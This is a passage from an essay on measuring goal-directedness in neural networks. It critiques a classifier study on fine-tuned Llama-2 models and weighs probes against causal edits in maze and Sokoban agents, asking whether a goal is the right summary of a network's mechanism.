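Researchers can study only a few networks in this much detail. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier that would recognise goal-directed systems in general. Their idea is that a policy is more goal-directed if we'd be more likely to get it by choosing a reward function at random and optimising for it than by choosing a policy at random. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

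G(π) = P(π | optimised for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and assigns a probability p that π came from optimisation, Bayes' rule makes the ratio p/(1 − p). For p = 0.8, the ratio is 4. Xu and Rivera also compare policies trained on sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, with policies trained on dense ones. They expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look further ahead.

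In small artificial environments with ten states, the classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy chose to stay where it was, which random policies did more often than optimised ones. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems, using either a dense loss that covered every token of the text or a sparse loss that covered only one token chosen at random. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart from their internal activity. On models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, it still separated sparse from dense training, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The researchers report over 70% accuracy in recognising the dense loss.

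But these two losses don't give the models different goals. Suppose the losses on a text's three tokens are 3, 2 and 1. The dense loss is their average, 2. If training picks one token at random each time, the sparse loss is 3, 2 or 1, which also averages 2. The gradients also match on average, so both models learn to predict the same text, but the sparse model receives noisier updates. The classifier may therefore detect how noisy the training was. Its success shows that a network's internal activity can carry traces of the training that caused it, but these traces don't identify any outcome that the network pursues.

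Xu and Rivera's other tests don't remove this doubt. They tested the classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that uses people's choices between pairs of replies, and it identified the model as sparse with about 66% accuracy. They call this result tentative. In a simulated taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected this to lower the policies' goal-directedness scores, but the scores hardly changed. They acknowledge that this counts against their classifiers, and that the lack of an agreed standard makes it hard to tell whether the classifiers measure goal-directedness at all. Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers using such methods collect examples of goal-directed systems and hope that a probe will generalise from them.

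### From a mechanism to a goal

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Suppose engineers give the table agent an extra unit that stores the lamp's cell but isn't connected to anything that controls the agent's moves. A probe could read the lamp's position from this unit perfectly, yet changing the unit wouldn't affect the moves. The critic in CoinRun is a somewhat similar real case, since its estimates were highest beside the end wall but didn't control the agent's moves. So the edits in the maze and Sokoban studies are better evidence than the probes or the pictures of channels.

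Even a representation that a network uses may fit several goals. The planning agent in the five-cell example uses the lamp's position, but each round ends when it reaches the lamp. It could have learned to reach lamps or to end rounds as quickly as possible, and overwriting the lamp's position would redirect it in either case. To test which it learned, the engineers could let some rounds continue after the agent reaches the lamp and end others when it reaches a bell, then train it further on what each object does. If it then went to the bell, that would suggest it had learned to end rounds. In the maze network, the channels that followed the cheese might have responded to anything of the same colour. The researchers called them "cheese channels" because of what they observed, but they would have to put other objects in the maze to find out how far the name applies.

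A full account of the mechanism might not mention goals at all. The network's weights determine what will happen after any edit, just as they determine its response to any input. Someone who traced every multiplication from the edited number to the final move would have explained the move completely. On the purpose-free view, mentioning a goal would add nothing to that explanation. The input-output mapping alone can't provide such an account because it doesn't cover edits to the network's internal activity. The table agent and the planning agent have the same mapping but respond differently when an engineer changes one stored number.

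The reply is that a goal can be the right summary of a mechanism, just as it can of behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes calling a system mechanistically goal-directed when doing so helps us explain and predict its internal structure. The planning agent meets this standard. If we know that it plans routes to the lamp, we can expect to find the lamp's position stored somewhere inside it, and we can predict what will happen if we overwrite that position with any of the other four cells. We could state the same predictions as a long list of calculations, but the list would leave out what they have in common.

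By this standard, a goal can also be the wrong summary. For the maze network, "it pursues the cheese" predicts the effect of many edits, but it fails for squares far from the agent's usual path and doesn't explain why straight-line distance matters. "It tends towards the top right and turns towards nearby cheese" accounts for more of the evidence and doesn't require the network to represent an outcome. The case for a goal is stronger in Sokoban, where the agent drops a route that won't work and finds another to the same kind of place. A description of only its responses to nearby boxes and walls would have to treat each change of route as a separate fact.
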